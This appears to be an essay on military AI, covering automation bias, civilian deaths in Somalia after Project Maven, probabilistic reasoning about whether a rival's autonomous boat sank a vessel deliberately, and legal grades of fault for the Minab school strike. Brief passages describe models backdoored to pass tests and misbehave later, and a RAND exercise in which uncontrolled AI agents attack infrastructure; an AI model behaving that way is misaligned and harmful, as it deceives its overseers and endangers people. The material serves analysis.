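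The biggest difference between the experiment and a fielded system may be how often the advice is wrong. In the experiment it was wrong about half the time, and in the easier rounds an attentive person could see this. A fielded system might be wrong once in 200 times. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera which found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied. If so, an 8% rate of following bad advice could be far too low an estimate for a reviewer who has not seen the software make a mistake for months.

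Real incidents do little to fill the gap, because investigators can interpret them in opposite ways. Kahn and colleagues argue that the crew that shot down Iran Air Flight 655 showed algorithm aversion by rejecting correct data from the ship's combat system. Crootof sees automation bias in the same event, with the crew deferring to a wrong symbol on the display. The recorded altitude and civilian code support Kahn and colleagues, at least for the data the crew misreported. But the crew may have trusted one part of the system and disregarded another.

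### Civilian harm in Somalia after Maven arrived

Somalia offers a rare chance to compare civilian harm before and after a force began using AI. Airwars, which records civilian harm from military action, published an analysis with The Intercept on 18 November 2026. The Intercept ran it as *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*. According to Manson's book, Maven reached Somalia's Baledogle airbase in December 2017. Shabibi compared Airwars' records for the two years before that date with those for the two years after.

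| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Strikes attributed to US forces | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes with reported civilian deaths or injuries | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |
| Minimum deaths per strike (calculated from the above) | 0.39 | 0.52 |

Minimum deaths roughly tripled, mostly because the number of strikes rose 2.4-fold. Deaths per strike rose by about a third. The share of strikes that harmed civilians rose from "1 in 7" to "more than 1 in 5", but the numbers are small. If those shares mean nine strikes out of 64 and 32 out of 153, a gap at least that large would arise by chance about one time in four if the underlying risk had not changed.

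Maven could be partly responsible for the increase in strikes, since the programme was meant to find more targets and speed up attacks. In that case it may have contributed to more deaths without making any single strike more dangerous. But the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used it, and The Intercept's article concedes that it is close to impossible to establish AI's role in enough cases to draw significant conclusions.

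There are other good explanations for the rise. In March 2017 President Trump reportedly designated parts of Somalia "areas of active hostilities", which, according to The Intercept (2020), removed the requirement of near certainty that a strike would not harm civilians. That year's changes also let lower-ranking commanders authorise strikes (Oladipo, 2026, *Why US airstrikes in Somalia are reaching record levels under Trump*). According to Shabibi's article, the military also came to use private contractors more. US Africa Command (AFRICOM) officials said the number of strikes was growing in 2019 because local forces had become more capable and were developing more targets (Air & Space Forces Magazine, 2019, *AFRICOM Pushes Back Against Claims of Civilian Casualties*).

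The count of deaths is disputed too. Airwars relies heavily on local reports, and the Bureau of Investigative Journalism gathered much of the information from before 2019, according to Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia*. Changes in press attention could therefore affect the figures. Official counts have been far lower. AFRICOM denied killing any civilians until April 2019, when it admitted two deaths from a strike a year earlier (PRI, 2019). By June 2026 it had confirmed six civilian deaths in all its years of operations in Somalia, while Airwars put the number at up to 170, according to Al Jazeera's *ماذا حدث في جمامي؟*. The choice between those two totals would change the estimated harm far more than any plausible effect of Maven would.

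The article contains no response from the Pentagon. A Palantir spokesperson replied that Maven's technology was critical to deterrence and to protecting civilians in war, but the quoted statement included no figures. Shabibi writes, with good reason, that there is no evidence that Maven reduced harm in Somalia. There is also little evidence that it made each strike more dangerous, and with so few strikes, a modest effect in either direction would be hard to detect.

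Breaking the dates down further would help separate the effect of Maven from that of the looser rules, because the "before" period includes about nine months under those rules, from March to December 2017. If the share of harmful strikes jumped in March and stayed level when Maven arrived in December, the rules would be the likelier cause, while a second jump in December would point towards Maven. There may be too few strikes in those nine months to tell. The Pentagon could provide much better evidence by releasing a list of which strikes used Maven and which harmed civilians, even without names or places.

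## Judging whether a rival meant the harm

B's assessor has until morning to tell ministers whether A meant to sink the patrol vessel. The assessor has no access to A's orders or logs and must infer intent from what B can observe, such as where A's other ships are and what A's government says.

The strength of evidence for a deliberate attack depends on how much more often the same evidence would appear after an ordered attack than after an accident. Almost any evidence, even an apology, is consistent with a deliberate attack, so consistency alone shows little. Washington's silence about Minab is weak evidence of a crime because silence is not much more likely after an ordered attack than after an accident.

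### What separates an order from an accident

Incidents like the sinking are too rare and varied for anyone to measure how often each sign appears, so the last column of this table is based on judgement.

| Evidence | Favours an order | Favours an accident | How well it separates them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice of target | A vessel that A had a known reason to sink | An ordinary vessel, or one that looks like a permitted target | Strongly if few vessels would have served A's purpose, otherwise weakly |
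| Timing | The eve of talks or a landing that the loss would affect | The hours after a software update, or thick fog | Weakly, because tension makes both more common |
| Follow-up | More attacks, or forces moving into the gap | A's other boats stop or turn back | Strongly if more attacks come, moderately if none do |
| Force posture | Unusual readiness before the event | Ships in port and crews on leave | Moderately |
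| What A gains | A benefit that analysts had predicted | A clear loss for A | Weakly |
| Intercepted messages | An order that names the vessel | Officers asking one another who fired | Strongly, if the messages are genuine |
| Admission | A story that B can disprove | An account that B can check and that costs A something | Weakly for speed, moderately for content |

The choice of target can be powerful evidence. Suppose B has 40 vessels in the strait and only one carries equipment for tracking A's submarines. An accident would hit that vessel about one time in 40. If an order would have picked it half the time, it is 20 times as likely to be the vessel hit under an order as in an accident. But B's analysts must have singled the vessel out beforehand, because after a loss people can find something special about nearly any ship. They must also have identified beforehand what A would gain,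 because somebody in A's government will benefit from almost any crisis.

B can learn more from A's posture before the sinking than from its posture afterwards. A command that plans an attack has reason to prepare for retaliation beforehand, by sending ships out of port or cancelling leave. After an accident, a frightened command may do the same because it expects B to retaliate.

Intercepted communications are the strongest evidence of whether A meant the harm, but A knows that B is listening and could stage a confused conversation to make the harm look accidental. An order from a supervisor ashore also wouldn't establish what A's naval command wanted.

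Several of these signs lose their value in an open war. When two American missiles hit the school in Minab, the United States was attacking more than 1,000 targets in a day, so an Iranian analyst could learn very little from raised readiness or further strikes. The analyst would have to rely more on the choice of target, and the Revolutionary Guard compound next door was an ordinary military reason to aim there. Strikes on several schools far from any base would have been much harder to explain as a mistake.

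A quick apology is easy to make, and a government planning an attack could write one in advance. An honest government may be slow to apologise because it does not yet know what happened. CSET's *Decoding Intentions*, a brief from a technology research centre at Georgetown University, recommends paying attention to costly signals, which are pledges or actions that would harm a government politically, financially or in reputation if it failed to follow through. By that standard, B learns little from A's expression of regret. A would send a stronger signal by taking its armed boats out of service and letting B's inspectors confirm it, because A would need those boats for another attack.

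A rival may doubt that an incident was an accident even when the evidence suggests it was. In March 2022 an Indian BrahMos missile came down in a thinly populated part of Pakistan. *Time to Act* (2023), a paper from the Washington think tank CNAS, says that India described the episode as an accident and that it caused no casualties, but raised fears that Pakistan might respond in kind. The location suggests an accident, since an attacker would normally want to hit something. But a suspicious analyst in Islamabad could still have wondered whether India was testing Pakistan's air defences.

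### Turning the evidence into odds

Assessors can combine several pieces of evidence by working in odds. The figures in this illustration are invented.

Suppose B's analysts put the chance of a deliberate attack at 30% before looking at what A did next. They might arrive at this figure if they had expected three ordered sinkings in the strait for every seven accidental ones, which gives odds of 3 to 7 that the sinking was ordered.

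A makes no further attack. The analysts would expect that after 30% of deliberate attacks and 90% of accidents, so it favours an accident by 3 to 1. A's forces also keep their usual posture, which the analysts would expect after 40% of deliberate attacks and 80% of accidents. That favours an accident by 2 to 1. Multiplying the starting odds by both ratios gives:

*3/7 × 30/90 × 40/80 = 1/14*

Odds of 1 to 14 mean one chance in 15, so the estimate has fallen from 30% to about 7%.

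The result depends heavily on the starting figure, which is the easiest part to leave unstated. On the same evidence, an analyst who began at 60% would end at 20%, and one who began at 10% would end at about 2%. If these two analysts argue only about what the unchanged posture means, they may never discover that they agree on that and disagree about A. Jones (1980), in *Escalation Space and Assumptions about Enemy Motivations*, argued that analysts who warn of attacks cannot avoid assumptions about what drives an enemy's decisions, and should therefore make them explicit.

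Nobody can know whether the right starting figure is 30% or 40%, but an assessor who writes "probably an accident" has made the same guess without showing it. Using numbers also shows which guesses matter. Changing the starting figure from 30% to 40% moves the final estimate only from 7% to 10%, so B's staff would do better to spend the night checking A's posture than arguing about the starting figure.

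### When a rival can stage an accident

The calculation assumed that A would usually follow up a deliberate attack. But a government that wants the sinking to look like an accident will not fire again or move its other ships.

Suppose this possibility weakens both pieces of evidence, so that each favours an accident by only 4 to 3. The odds that the harm was deliberate become 3/7 × 3/4 × 3/4 = 27/112, which is a probability of about 19%, nearly three times the earlier figure for the same observations.

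That figure is for a very devious rival. If staged accidents look exactly like real ones, A would have to disguise between half and five-eighths of its deliberate attacks as accidents to weaken the evidence that much. B's analysts should not assume A does this merely because it is possible, and they can check whether A has a record of doing it.

Some states do conceal their responsibility for attacks. *Can you have it both ways?* (Pischedda, Cheon and Moller, 2024) studies unclaimed coercive attacks, in which the attacker harms an opponent without admitting responsibility. In a staged accident, the attacker admits the act but denies the intent. This works poorly as a threat if B fully believes the excuse, because B then learns nothing about A's resolve. A government that wants to frighten its rival may therefore prefer a slightly implausible excuse, while one that only wants the vessel gone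 would want the most convincing excuse it can find.

The calculation also treats the two pieces of evidence as independent, which they probably aren't. If A ordered an attack and then held its fire, it may have wanted only a single strike and so had little reason to move its other ships. After such an attack, the posture might stay unchanged 80% of the time, as it does after accidents. The unchanged posture would then add no evidence beyond the lack of follow-up, and the estimate would stay at odds of 1 to 7, or about 13%, instead of falling to 7%.

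Staging makes this double counting worse, because one decision to stage an accident produces many reassuring signs at once. If B treated six signs as independent, each favouring an accident by 4 to 3, its estimate of the probability that the harm was deliberate would fall from 30% to 7%. But suppose A stages half its deliberate attacks well enough to reproduce all six signs. B's estimate should then stay above about 18%, however many such signs it collects, because the staged attacks would produce them all.

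B needs evidence that someone planning a deliberate attack would have found hard or expensive to arrange. Complaints by A's sailors about the recognition software are much stronger evidence of an accident if B intercepted them in the spring than if they appear the day after the sinking. B should also trace each report to its origin, because three allied services repeating the same intercept provide only one piece of evidence.

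### What delegation to software changes

When a sailor fires a torpedo, the order may come minutes before the shot, and the other side may intercept it. An autonomous boat can leave port with its permissions already loaded, so the last human decision may come weeks before it fires.

The lack of any intercepted order is one of the better signs of an accident, but it is a weaker sign when orders are loaded in port instead of sent by radio. Suppose B intercepts 60% of the attack orders that A sends by radio. B would then hear nothing before 40% of ordered attacks and before every accident, so hearing nothing is 2.5 times as likely before an accident as before an ordered attack. If A instead loads its orders in port, where B would discover only 5% of them, finding no order is only about 1.05 times as likely before an accident.

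B would learn more from a late change to the permissions. A commander who widens the area where boats may fire, on the day B's vessels are due to pass through it, has come close to ordering an attack, even without naming a target. But B might see only that A's boats are behaving differently, which a faulty update could also cause.

Even A may not know why its boat fired. A log could show that the software classified the patrol vessel as a practice hulk with 97% confidence, but not why. Poor training data could produce that entry, and so could an officer who deliberately trained the software on pictures of B's vessels labelled as hulks. A's failure to explain the sinking is therefore only weak evidence of bad faith. A could offer better evidence of an accident by letting outsiders watch a similar boat make the same mistake, although a boat with a planted fault would make it too.

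"The machine did it" is an attractive excuse because it is hard to check. In *Smoke and Mirrors*, Morse and Pratt (2025) ran survey experiments on how people respond when a foreign government is accused of aggression or human rights abuses. Both flat denials and excuses citing special circumstances reduced support for punishment among the American public. Foreign policy professionals from around the world, recruited through LinkedIn, responded similarly. When an international organisation contradicted the government, this fully cancelled the effect of a denial but only part of the effect of an excuse.

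A government that has just sunk a ship might admit the act but blame a software fault. Albader (2023), in *Exploring the Applicability of Force Majeure for AI Mistakes in Armed Conflict*, considers whether a state could use such a fault as a legal defence. The experiments don't show that this excuse works as well as others. Just Security's *The Path to War is Paved with Obscure Intentions* cites research suggesting that national security experts may forgive an AI-directed error less readily than a human one, so blaming an officer's mistake might work better.

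The excuse also becomes less believable as the system becomes more reliable. Suppose B's analysts think A orders an attack in one encounter out of 10,000. If A's boats fire by mistake in one encounter out of 1,000, mistaken attacks outnumber ordered ones by ten to one, and the chance that a given attack was ordered is about 9%. If A improves the boats until they fire by mistake only once in 100,000 encounters, attacks become much rarer, but the chance that a given one was ordered rises to 91%.

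B may also misjudge how reliable A's boats are. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* describes how new technologies often go through periods of hype, when people overestimate how well a system works, and periods of mistrust, when they underestimate it. B would be too quick to reject a true account of a malfunction during the hype, and too quick to accept a false one later, when the boats have improved but still have a bad reputation. If A's navy has spent years calling its boats flawless, it will also have trouble persuading anyone that one of them mistook a crewed warship for a hulk.

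### Tampering by a third party

A third state, C, may have tampered with A's boat to start a fight between A and B, or simply to discredit the boats.

*AI Decision Support Systems*, a paper from the AI policy think tank IAPS, lists several ways an adversary can tamper with a military AI system. The adversary can corrupt the data from which a model learns, or feed it false sensor readings during an operation. It can also alter a model so that it behaves normally in tests and misbehaves later, which would leave the state using it sincerely believing that its software had been sound. Researchers have observed these failures in experiments with advanced models.

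Less subtle interference already sends weapons into countries that nobody meant to hit. On 29 May 2026, a drone carrying 50 kilograms of explosive struck a residential building in the Romanian town of Galați and injured two people. Just Security's *Drones Over Europe* recounts that Romania's president identified the drone as Russian and suggested that Ukrainian air defences had hit it and knocked it off course. Vladimir Putin suggested it might have been Ukrainian. The same month, three Ukrainian drones crossed into Latvia, probably because of Russian electronic warfare. One exploded at an oil storage site, though neither Ukraine nor Russia necessarily wanted to damage it.

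B's assessor should start by checking what B's own forces were doing, because their jamming could have confused A's boat. Discovering this after ministers had accused A of murder would embarrass B's government.

Tampering is hard to detect from A's behaviour, since A would react to it much as it would to any other accident. Suppose the analysts start with estimates of 30% for an order, 60% for an accident within A's forces and 10% for tampering. If there is no follow-up and A's posture doesn't change, the probability of an order falls to 7%, while that of an ordinary accident rises to 80% and that of tampering to 13%. Tampering is then nearly twice as likely as an order, although none of the evidence points to C.

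To tell tampering from an ordinary fault, B needs technical evidence, such as signs of intrusion in A's network or false signals that B's own receivers recorded in the strait. A holds most of this evidence and has an interest in blaming C. Without data, an accusation is weak evidence because A can make it almost as easily as it can apologize.

### An attack with no human behind it

Another possibility is that nobody, in A or anywhere else, gave the order. An AI system might act outside its instructions for reasons other than a mistake about what it was looking at.

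A well-chosen target, good timing and a second attack are usually evidence that a government planned the harm. They are weaker evidence when an AI agent is involved, because the agent can plan too, and its attack could look more like an order than an accident would. B would have to look for signs that A's government was bewildered by a competent attack, such as attempts to recall its boats, or for damage by the system to A's own ships. A plan by A would also be less likely if several unfriendly states suffered similar attacks at once.

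*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of a RAND exercise, begun in spring 2025, that explored such a case. Players took the parts of senior American officials advising the president. In the scenario, a cyber attack had hit robots, drones, driverless vehicles, and water and power systems, and killed 26 people in Los Angeles. Similar attacks were happening around the world, and the players did not know who was responsible.

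The players' preferred response depended on whom they suspected. If China was responsible, they considered the attack an act of war and wanted to forestall Chinese moves elsewhere, such as around Taiwan. If terrorists were responsible, they wanted an international coalition that included China. If an AI agent had acted on its own, they thought the United States would quickly need China's help to lock down networks and stop the agent from spreading. A week later in the story, the players learned that uncontrolled AI agents were behind the attack. If the United States had begun mobilising against China in the first week, it would have been threatening a country whose help it now needed.

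Some steps made sense under every explanation, such as strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and isolating data centres that might be compromised. The players also said that fear of further attacks would push them towards more aggressive action. That is a reason to work out early whether more attacks are coming, even if the culprit is still unknown.

The exercise cannot show how likely such an event is, because RAND wrote it into the story. It is also uncertain evidence of what a real cabinet would do, since 33 of the 50 players were analysts and 17 were current or former officials. It does show how much a government could lose by considering only human suspects. There is also a danger that a rival will use "our AI went rogue" as a more dramatic form of the excuse "the machine did it", and B should demand at least as much evidence for it.

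### Why rivals look more purposeful than they are

The odds are only as accurate as the analysts' sense of how A behaves, and the political scientist Robert Jervis gave reasons to think this sense is biased. His *Hypotheses on Misperception* (1968) proposed that states see others as more centralised, disciplined and coordinated than they are. Officials know about the quarrels and confusion behind their own government's decisions, but they see only the results of the other side's decisions. They therefore construct a rational plan that would explain those results, even though they know such an explanation would not fit their own policies.

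One of Jervis's examples is the dispute over Samoa in the late 1880s. The American and German governments were trying to settle it while their agents on the islands behaved provocatively. Each government tended to assume that its own agents were following instructions and that the other side's agents were carrying out official policy. An armed boat that goes beyond its instructions puts A and B in the same position. Officers on both sides agree that the boat could not have done anything A's officers had not authorised.

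Jervis suggested that a state harmed by another's action also tends to believe that the harm was the purpose. Chu, Holmes and Traven (2020), in *Inferring Intentions from Consequences*, found a similar pattern in two survey experiments about civilian deaths and the destruction of heritage sites in war. People were more likely to call an action intentional when its consequences were bad than when the consequences of an otherwise identical action were good.

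Those respondents were ordinary citizens, and trained analysts may do better. Still, B's assessor can check the conclusion by asking whether it would change if all eleven sailors had survived. The number of deaths may depend only on where the crew were sleeping. It is evidence of intent only if an ordered attack would have been more likely than an accident to kill that many.

Jervis also thought that states overestimate hostility in general, but his evidence was a collection of historical cases, which can illustrate a tendency but not measure it. He added that correcting the tendency might not serve a state's interests, because mistaking an enemy for a friend may do far more harm than the reverse. That is a good reason for B to take precautions at 7%, but not to report the 7% as 40%, because ministers would then count the danger twice when they allowed for the consequences of being wrong.

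### Excusing a real probe

An analyst who has absorbed these warnings may explain away a real attack. In 1940 Britain and Norway detected German ships moving towards Norway. They expected the Germans to try to break through the British blockade into the Atlantic, and the ships' course seemed to confirm it. But the ships were on their way to invade Norway. Jervis thought the British and Norwegian interpretation was reasonable, but that they should have been less confident in it because the ships' course fitted both plans.

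A rival can exploit this with small probes, each of which could pass for an accident. Suppose A's boats stray across the agreed line by mistake about once a year. Three crossings in one month would then happen by chance in only about one month in 11,000. An analyst who examines each crossing separately and finds a plausible excuse every time will miss how unlikely the three are together.

But accidents can also repeat when they share a cause. A bad software update could send a dozen boats off course in a week, and drones used in a war next door have many chances to stray. According to a count cited by Just Security, the strike on Galați was at least the 28th Russian drone incursion into Romanian airspace, but Romania's military still told the public that it was not an attack on the country. To tell a probe from a shared fault, B can check whether A's boats also stray in places where A could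 learn nothing about B's defences, and whether the crossings stop once A has installed a fix.

Some threats are real, and perceiving them more accurately will not remove them. Jervis (1988), in *War and Misperception*, pointed out that war can occur even when both sides see each other accurately.

### Who should interpret intent

In a brief on AI and military decisions, CSET recommends using AI for narrow questions that suit it and having people handle problems such as interpreting an adversary's intent. Leaders want AI to reduce their uncertainty about a rival, but technical failures in the AI add new uncertainty.

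Software can count missiles or compare tonight's ship movements with last year's because it has many examples to work from. It has very few examples of governments deciding whether to start a war, and the true reasons for those decisions often stay secret for decades. Just Security's *The Path to War is Paved with Obscure Intentions* makes a related point about the Cuban missile crisis. President Kennedy's central question was how far the Soviet Union was willing to go, and a better count of the missiles would not have answered it.

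People also lack data, and they have the biases Jervis described. A model might weigh the odds more consistently than a frightened minister, but this is uncertain because language models often change their answers to the same question about escalation. Nobody has shown which would judge intent better in a real crisis, so the claim that people are more accurate is a weak basis for CSET's recommendation.

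The risk of deception is a better reason to have a person judge whether the harm was deliberate. If A obtains a copy of the model that B uses, it can try thousands of staged accidents on it until one passes as genuine. A cannot rehearse on a human assessor in that way. A person can also go beyond the question they were given, for instance by asking whether B's own jammers were on that night.

Software can still search old intercepts for complaints about A's boats, trace several reports to a common source and show how much the final figure depends on each guess. The assessor should write down the starting estimate and the expected signs before seeing the model's answer, because a fluent explanation is hard to forget.

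Having people judge intent takes longer than a crew forty seconds from A's boats has. But to defend itself, the crew only needs to know whether a boat is about to fire, not what A's naval command wanted.

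## Grading fault between accident and intent

If B's assessor puts the chance that A ordered the sinking at 7%, the remaining 93% covers very different possibilities. A's engineers may have tested the boats for years and still missed a fault that nobody could have foreseen. Or A's admirals may have known that the software confused patrol vessels with practice hulks, and sent the boats out anyway because a fix would have kept them in port until spring. Nobody in A wanted eleven sailors to drown in either case, but B has much more to fear from A's navy if the admirals knew about the fault.

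### Five degrees of fault

Criminal lawyers grade fault by what a person had in mind. Four of the grades below follow the Model Penal Code, a 1962 template for American criminal law. The last covers errors for which the person deserves no blame.

Suppose countries A and B are at war, and a commander from A sends drones into one of B's cities to destroy missile launchers, with software choosing the targets. In trials, the software chose the wrong vehicle one time in 50 in open country but one time in five in cities, because a fire engine with a ladder on its roof looks much like a launcher from above. A drone destroys a fire engine and kills its crew of six.

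| Degree | State of mind | The commander |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Wants the harm | Wants the fire engines destroyed so that the city will burn, and plans to blame the software |
| Knowledge | Does not want the harm but is practically certain that it will happen | Wants only launchers destroyed, has read the test report and sends 40 drones |
| Recklessness | Goes ahead despite awareness of a serious risk | Has read the report and sends one drone, although an operator could have checked the target on video |
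| Negligence | Is unaware of a risk that a careful person would have noticed | Never opened the report, which came with the drones |
| Blameless error | Took all the care that anyone could reasonably expect | Asked for the test results and received a convincing forgery from the manufacturer |

The wreck of the fire engine would look the same in all five versions, so an investigator would learn more from a record of when the commander opened the report.

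The number of drones matters because the risks accumulate. One drone has an 80% chance of choosing correctly, but the chance that all 40 do is 0.8^40, or about one in 7,500. A commander who sends them one at a time, thinking about each in the same way, moves from recklessness to something close to knowing that at least one will choose wrongly. That alone does not make the commander a criminal. A ministry that builds a motorway also knows that some drivers will die on it, and most people accept this because the road is useful and the ministry has paid for crash barriers. For the same reason, the Model Penal Code counts a risk as reckless only if it is both substantial and unjustifiable.

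It is harder to grade the fault of a commander who suspects what a report contains and so leaves it unopened. American courts often treat such wilful blindness as equivalent to knowledge.

Even in the blameless version, the manufacturer is at fault for forging the results. Each grade applies to a person, so an assessor may need several for one event. At Minab, the analyst who logged the change to the site in 2019, the staff who approved the target and the officials who cut the civilian-harm teams could all receive different grades.

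### The duty to verify and the ban on indiscriminate attacks

Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails*, a legal analysis of the Minab strike, distinguishes between lawful, unlawful and criminal attacks. An attack can break the law of war without anyone having committed a crime.

Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty, requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify that a target is military. The United States never ratified it, but a duty to take feasible precautions is also part of customary law, which binds states that have not joined the treaty. "Feasible" means practicable in the circumstances, including the military ones, and lawyers judge it by what a reasonable commander would have done with the information available at the time. A patrol under fire may have only seconds to check a target, while the drone commander could have used the available video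 link.

According to Prospect's *The US guided missile attack on a school in Minab* (2026), the planners had selected 13 targets in advance, 12 of them inside the Revolutionary Guard compound. Hindustan Times reports that the administration's order for an overwhelming assault left less time to finalise targets. Washington could therefore argue that fuller checks were not feasible, but that argument would be stronger for a country responding to an attack than for one that chose when to attack and could have begun with fewer targets.

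Nasu (2025), in *The Rule of Law in Armed Conflict*, cautions that civilian deaths alone do not prove that an attacker broke the duty to verify. At Minab there is evidence beyond the deaths. Amnesty International's *USA/Iran* treats reliance on outdated intelligence as a serious violation of that duty. Opinio Juris' *The Iranian School Strike* (2026) also considers a breach likely if staff relied on flawed AI output and nobody tried to confirm the target visually.

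A separate rule bans indiscriminate attacks, including those not directed at a specific military objective and those using weapons that cannot be directed at one. Whether a weapon is accurate enough depends partly on where a force uses it. Just Security's *The UN Report and Indiscriminate Attacks in Yemen* explains that rockets and artillery accurate enough for thinly populated areas may not be accurate enough for a crowded town. The drone commander's software has a similar problem, even though the drones fly exactly where it steers them.

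### When a breach becomes a war crime

A failure to take precautions is not in itself a war crime, according to the Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US' strike on the Minab school in Iran*. A conviction also requires a guilty state of mind (*mens rea*).

The Rome Statute, the treaty that established the International Criminal Court, makes it a crime to intentionally direct attacks against civilians. Its general rule requires intent and knowledge, and awareness that a result will follow in the ordinary course of events can be enough. This clearly covers a commander who wants fire engines destroyed and excludes one who carelessly failed to open the report.

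Lawyers disagree about whether recklessness is enough for a war crime. In 2003 the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia convicted Stanislav Galić, who had commanded the forces besieging Sarajevo, and held that attacking civilians "wilfully" includes doing so recklessly. The debate grew after an American attack on a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, killed 42 people in 2015. *Recklessness, Intent, and War Crimes* (2021) questions the widely accepted view that recklessness is enough under customary law.

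Opinio Juris' *Was the Kunduz Hospital Attack a War Crime?* (2016) explains one danger of stretching "intentionally" to include recklessness. A commander may lawfully bomb an arms factory knowing that some nearby civilians will die, as long as the expected deaths are not excessive. If recklessness counted as intent, a prosecutor could charge that commander with attacking civilians, and the court might never consider whether the deaths were excessive.

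The objection is convincing for harm to people near a real military target. It is weaker when the attacker was reckless about whether the target was military. A court could punish the drone commander for that recklessness and still judge the factory bombing by whether the harm was excessive.

Military law offers an easier route to punishment. Lawyers, Guns & Money's *Minab Revisited* (2026) quotes the legal analyst Orenstein, who suggests using Article 92 of the American military code. A prosecutor would have to show that someone had a legal duty and culpably neglected it, but not that they intended to hit a school, so the charge would cover the commander who never opened the report.

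### The UN mission's finding on Minab

On 17 September 2026, the UN Human Rights Council's Independent International Fact-Finding Mission on Iran published its findings on Minab. The mission found "reasonable grounds to believe" that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. Opinio Juris' *The Iran IIFFM's Unconvincing War Crimes Analysis* (2026) reproduces the central paragraph of the findings.

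UN inquiries commonly use the standard of "reasonable grounds to believe", as the UN Fact-Finding Mission on Iran did in its 2025 report on Iran's treatment of protesters. International Criminal Court judges use the same wording when deciding whether to issue an arrest warrant, but they need proof beyond reasonable doubt to convict.

*UN* (2026), from the Center for Human Rights in Iran, says that the mission interviewed 73 people and examined satellite images, videos and medical records, though much of this evidence concerned Iran's killing of protesters. The United States did not answer the mission's requests for information. The mission could therefore establish what hit the school and what the building looked like much more easily than what American officers were thinking.

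The Straits Times' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*, a Reuters report, says the mission found that the school was clearly identifiable as civilian and found no evidence of military use. American forces had failed to update their intelligence or confirm that the building was a military objective. Reuters paraphrases the mission as saying this was more than mere negligence, and quotes its finding that the United States had ordered the strikes "while being aware of a substantial risk of striking a civilian object". According to Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*, the mission also concluded that the school was the intended point of impact, which rules out a stray missile.

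The mission said that the United States had relied on intelligence suggesting that a senior Iranian commander was at the site. This is hard to reconcile with the September account, in which officials described an old database entry that nobody had corrected. Both could be true if planners thought the commander was somewhere in the compound. But someone who expects to find a particular person in a building has more reason to study recent pictures of it than someone working through a list of 1,000 targets.

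The White House replied that the UN human rights body had "accomplished nothing for human rights", according to The Indian Express' *A UN mission says the US likely committed war crimes in Iran*. Gulf News reports that the State Department also rejected the finding. In June, President Trump had said that "nobody" attacked the school on purpose. That may well be true, but it does not rebut the mission's finding, because an attack can be reckless without being deliberate.

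The finding is weakest where it infers from an obvious risk that the Americans were aware of it. The painted walls and football pitch show that anyone who looked properly would have seen a school, which is good evidence of negligence. Recklessness requires that someone recognised the risk and went ahead anyway. The Asser Institute considers the failure so glaring that it would be hard to argue that the people who chose the target had not at least accepted the risk. But if the staff thought Maven would flag outdated intelligence, as officials later said, some of them may honestly have believed that the check had happened. Amnesty International graded that kind of case lower, writing that a failure to recognise the school would indicate "gross negligence".

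"Indiscriminate" may also be the wrong word. The missiles were aimed at one building, whereas the standard example of an indiscriminate attack is rocket fire into a town. The mission's reading works only if an accurate attack on a building can be indiscriminate because the attacker was reckless about what the building was. Rona (2026), in *Parsing the UN Fact-Finding Mission's Report on U.S. Strikes in Iran*, writes that the mission could have said more to make a convincing case.

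The case for recklessness might be stronger against the people who designed the campaign. An officer approving one target might reasonably not worry about a small risk of error, but over 1,000 targets even a low error rate makes a mistake almost certain. Officials who knew the database was unreliable, had cut the civilian-harm staff and ordered 1,000 strikes in a day could hardly call a mistake unforeseeable. It is much less certain that a criminal court would convict anyone for accepting a risk spread over a whole campaign.

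The mission reached a similar conclusion about a strike on a sports centre in Lamerd that killed 22 people. Rona attributes this finding to the choice of a weapon that scatters fragments over a wide area. US Central Command had said in March that it launched no strikes into the city on the day of the strike. If American forces did fire the weapon, awareness may be easier to prove in this case, because whoever chose it presumably knew its effects.

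### State responsibility for an accident

The mission wrote that "the United States" had committed a war crime, but international criminal courts try people, not countries. A country can be responsible even if nobody is convicted. Under articles that the UN's International Law Commission completed in 2001, a country is responsible when its armed forces breach its obligations, and it owes reparation. If the drone commander negligently failed to verify the target, A would owe B reparation for the fire engine even if no court could convict the commander.

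The sinking in the strait raises a different question because A and B were at peace. The UN Charter bans force between states but allows self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". Suppose A's boat fired because its software wrongly detected an attack. On a strict reading, A broke the Charter even if it had been careful, because no attack had occurred. On a lenient reading, A is excused if its mistake was honest and reasonable. After the Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 in 1988, the United States suggested that a state might not be responsible for such a mistake, and several other governments seemed to agree.

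A boat cannot hold an honest belief, so lawyers would have to apply the lenient test to the people who built, tested and deployed it. They would examine whether A had trained the software on enough pictures of patrol vessels, tested the boats in crowded waters and asked its own hackers to attack them. States have not agreed on how much of this a reasonable government must do.

State A might instead plead *force majeure*, an unforeseen event beyond its control that made compliance impossible. This defence fails if the state's own conduct helped to cause the event or if the state had accepted the risk. A state whose navy armed a boat, set its permissions and sent it into a disputed strait would struggle to use this defence. The defence might be stronger if a third state had hacked a well-protected boat.

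Prosecutors and claimants may therefore argue over different boundaries. A war-crimes trial may depend on whether a commander was reckless or negligent. In a claim against a state under the lenient reading, the parties argue over whether the state's mistake was negligent or blameless.

### The dispute over an accountability gap

Critics of autonomous weapons have long warned of an "accountability gap". Bo (2025) explains in *Countering the "Humans vs. AWS" Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* that an accident with a military AI system, even a fatal one, falls outside the definitions of war crimes if the people who develop and use the system neither intend nor know of the harm. In that case, no one has the state of mind required for a conviction.

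Kevin Jon Heller, an international lawyer, replied in 2023 that a soldier who kills civilians by mistake also commits no war crime. On this view, the accountability gaps created by autonomous weapons matter only if they are larger than those that already exist with human soldiers. Because the machines lack human fear and anger, Heller also expects them to choose targets more accurately than soldiers do.

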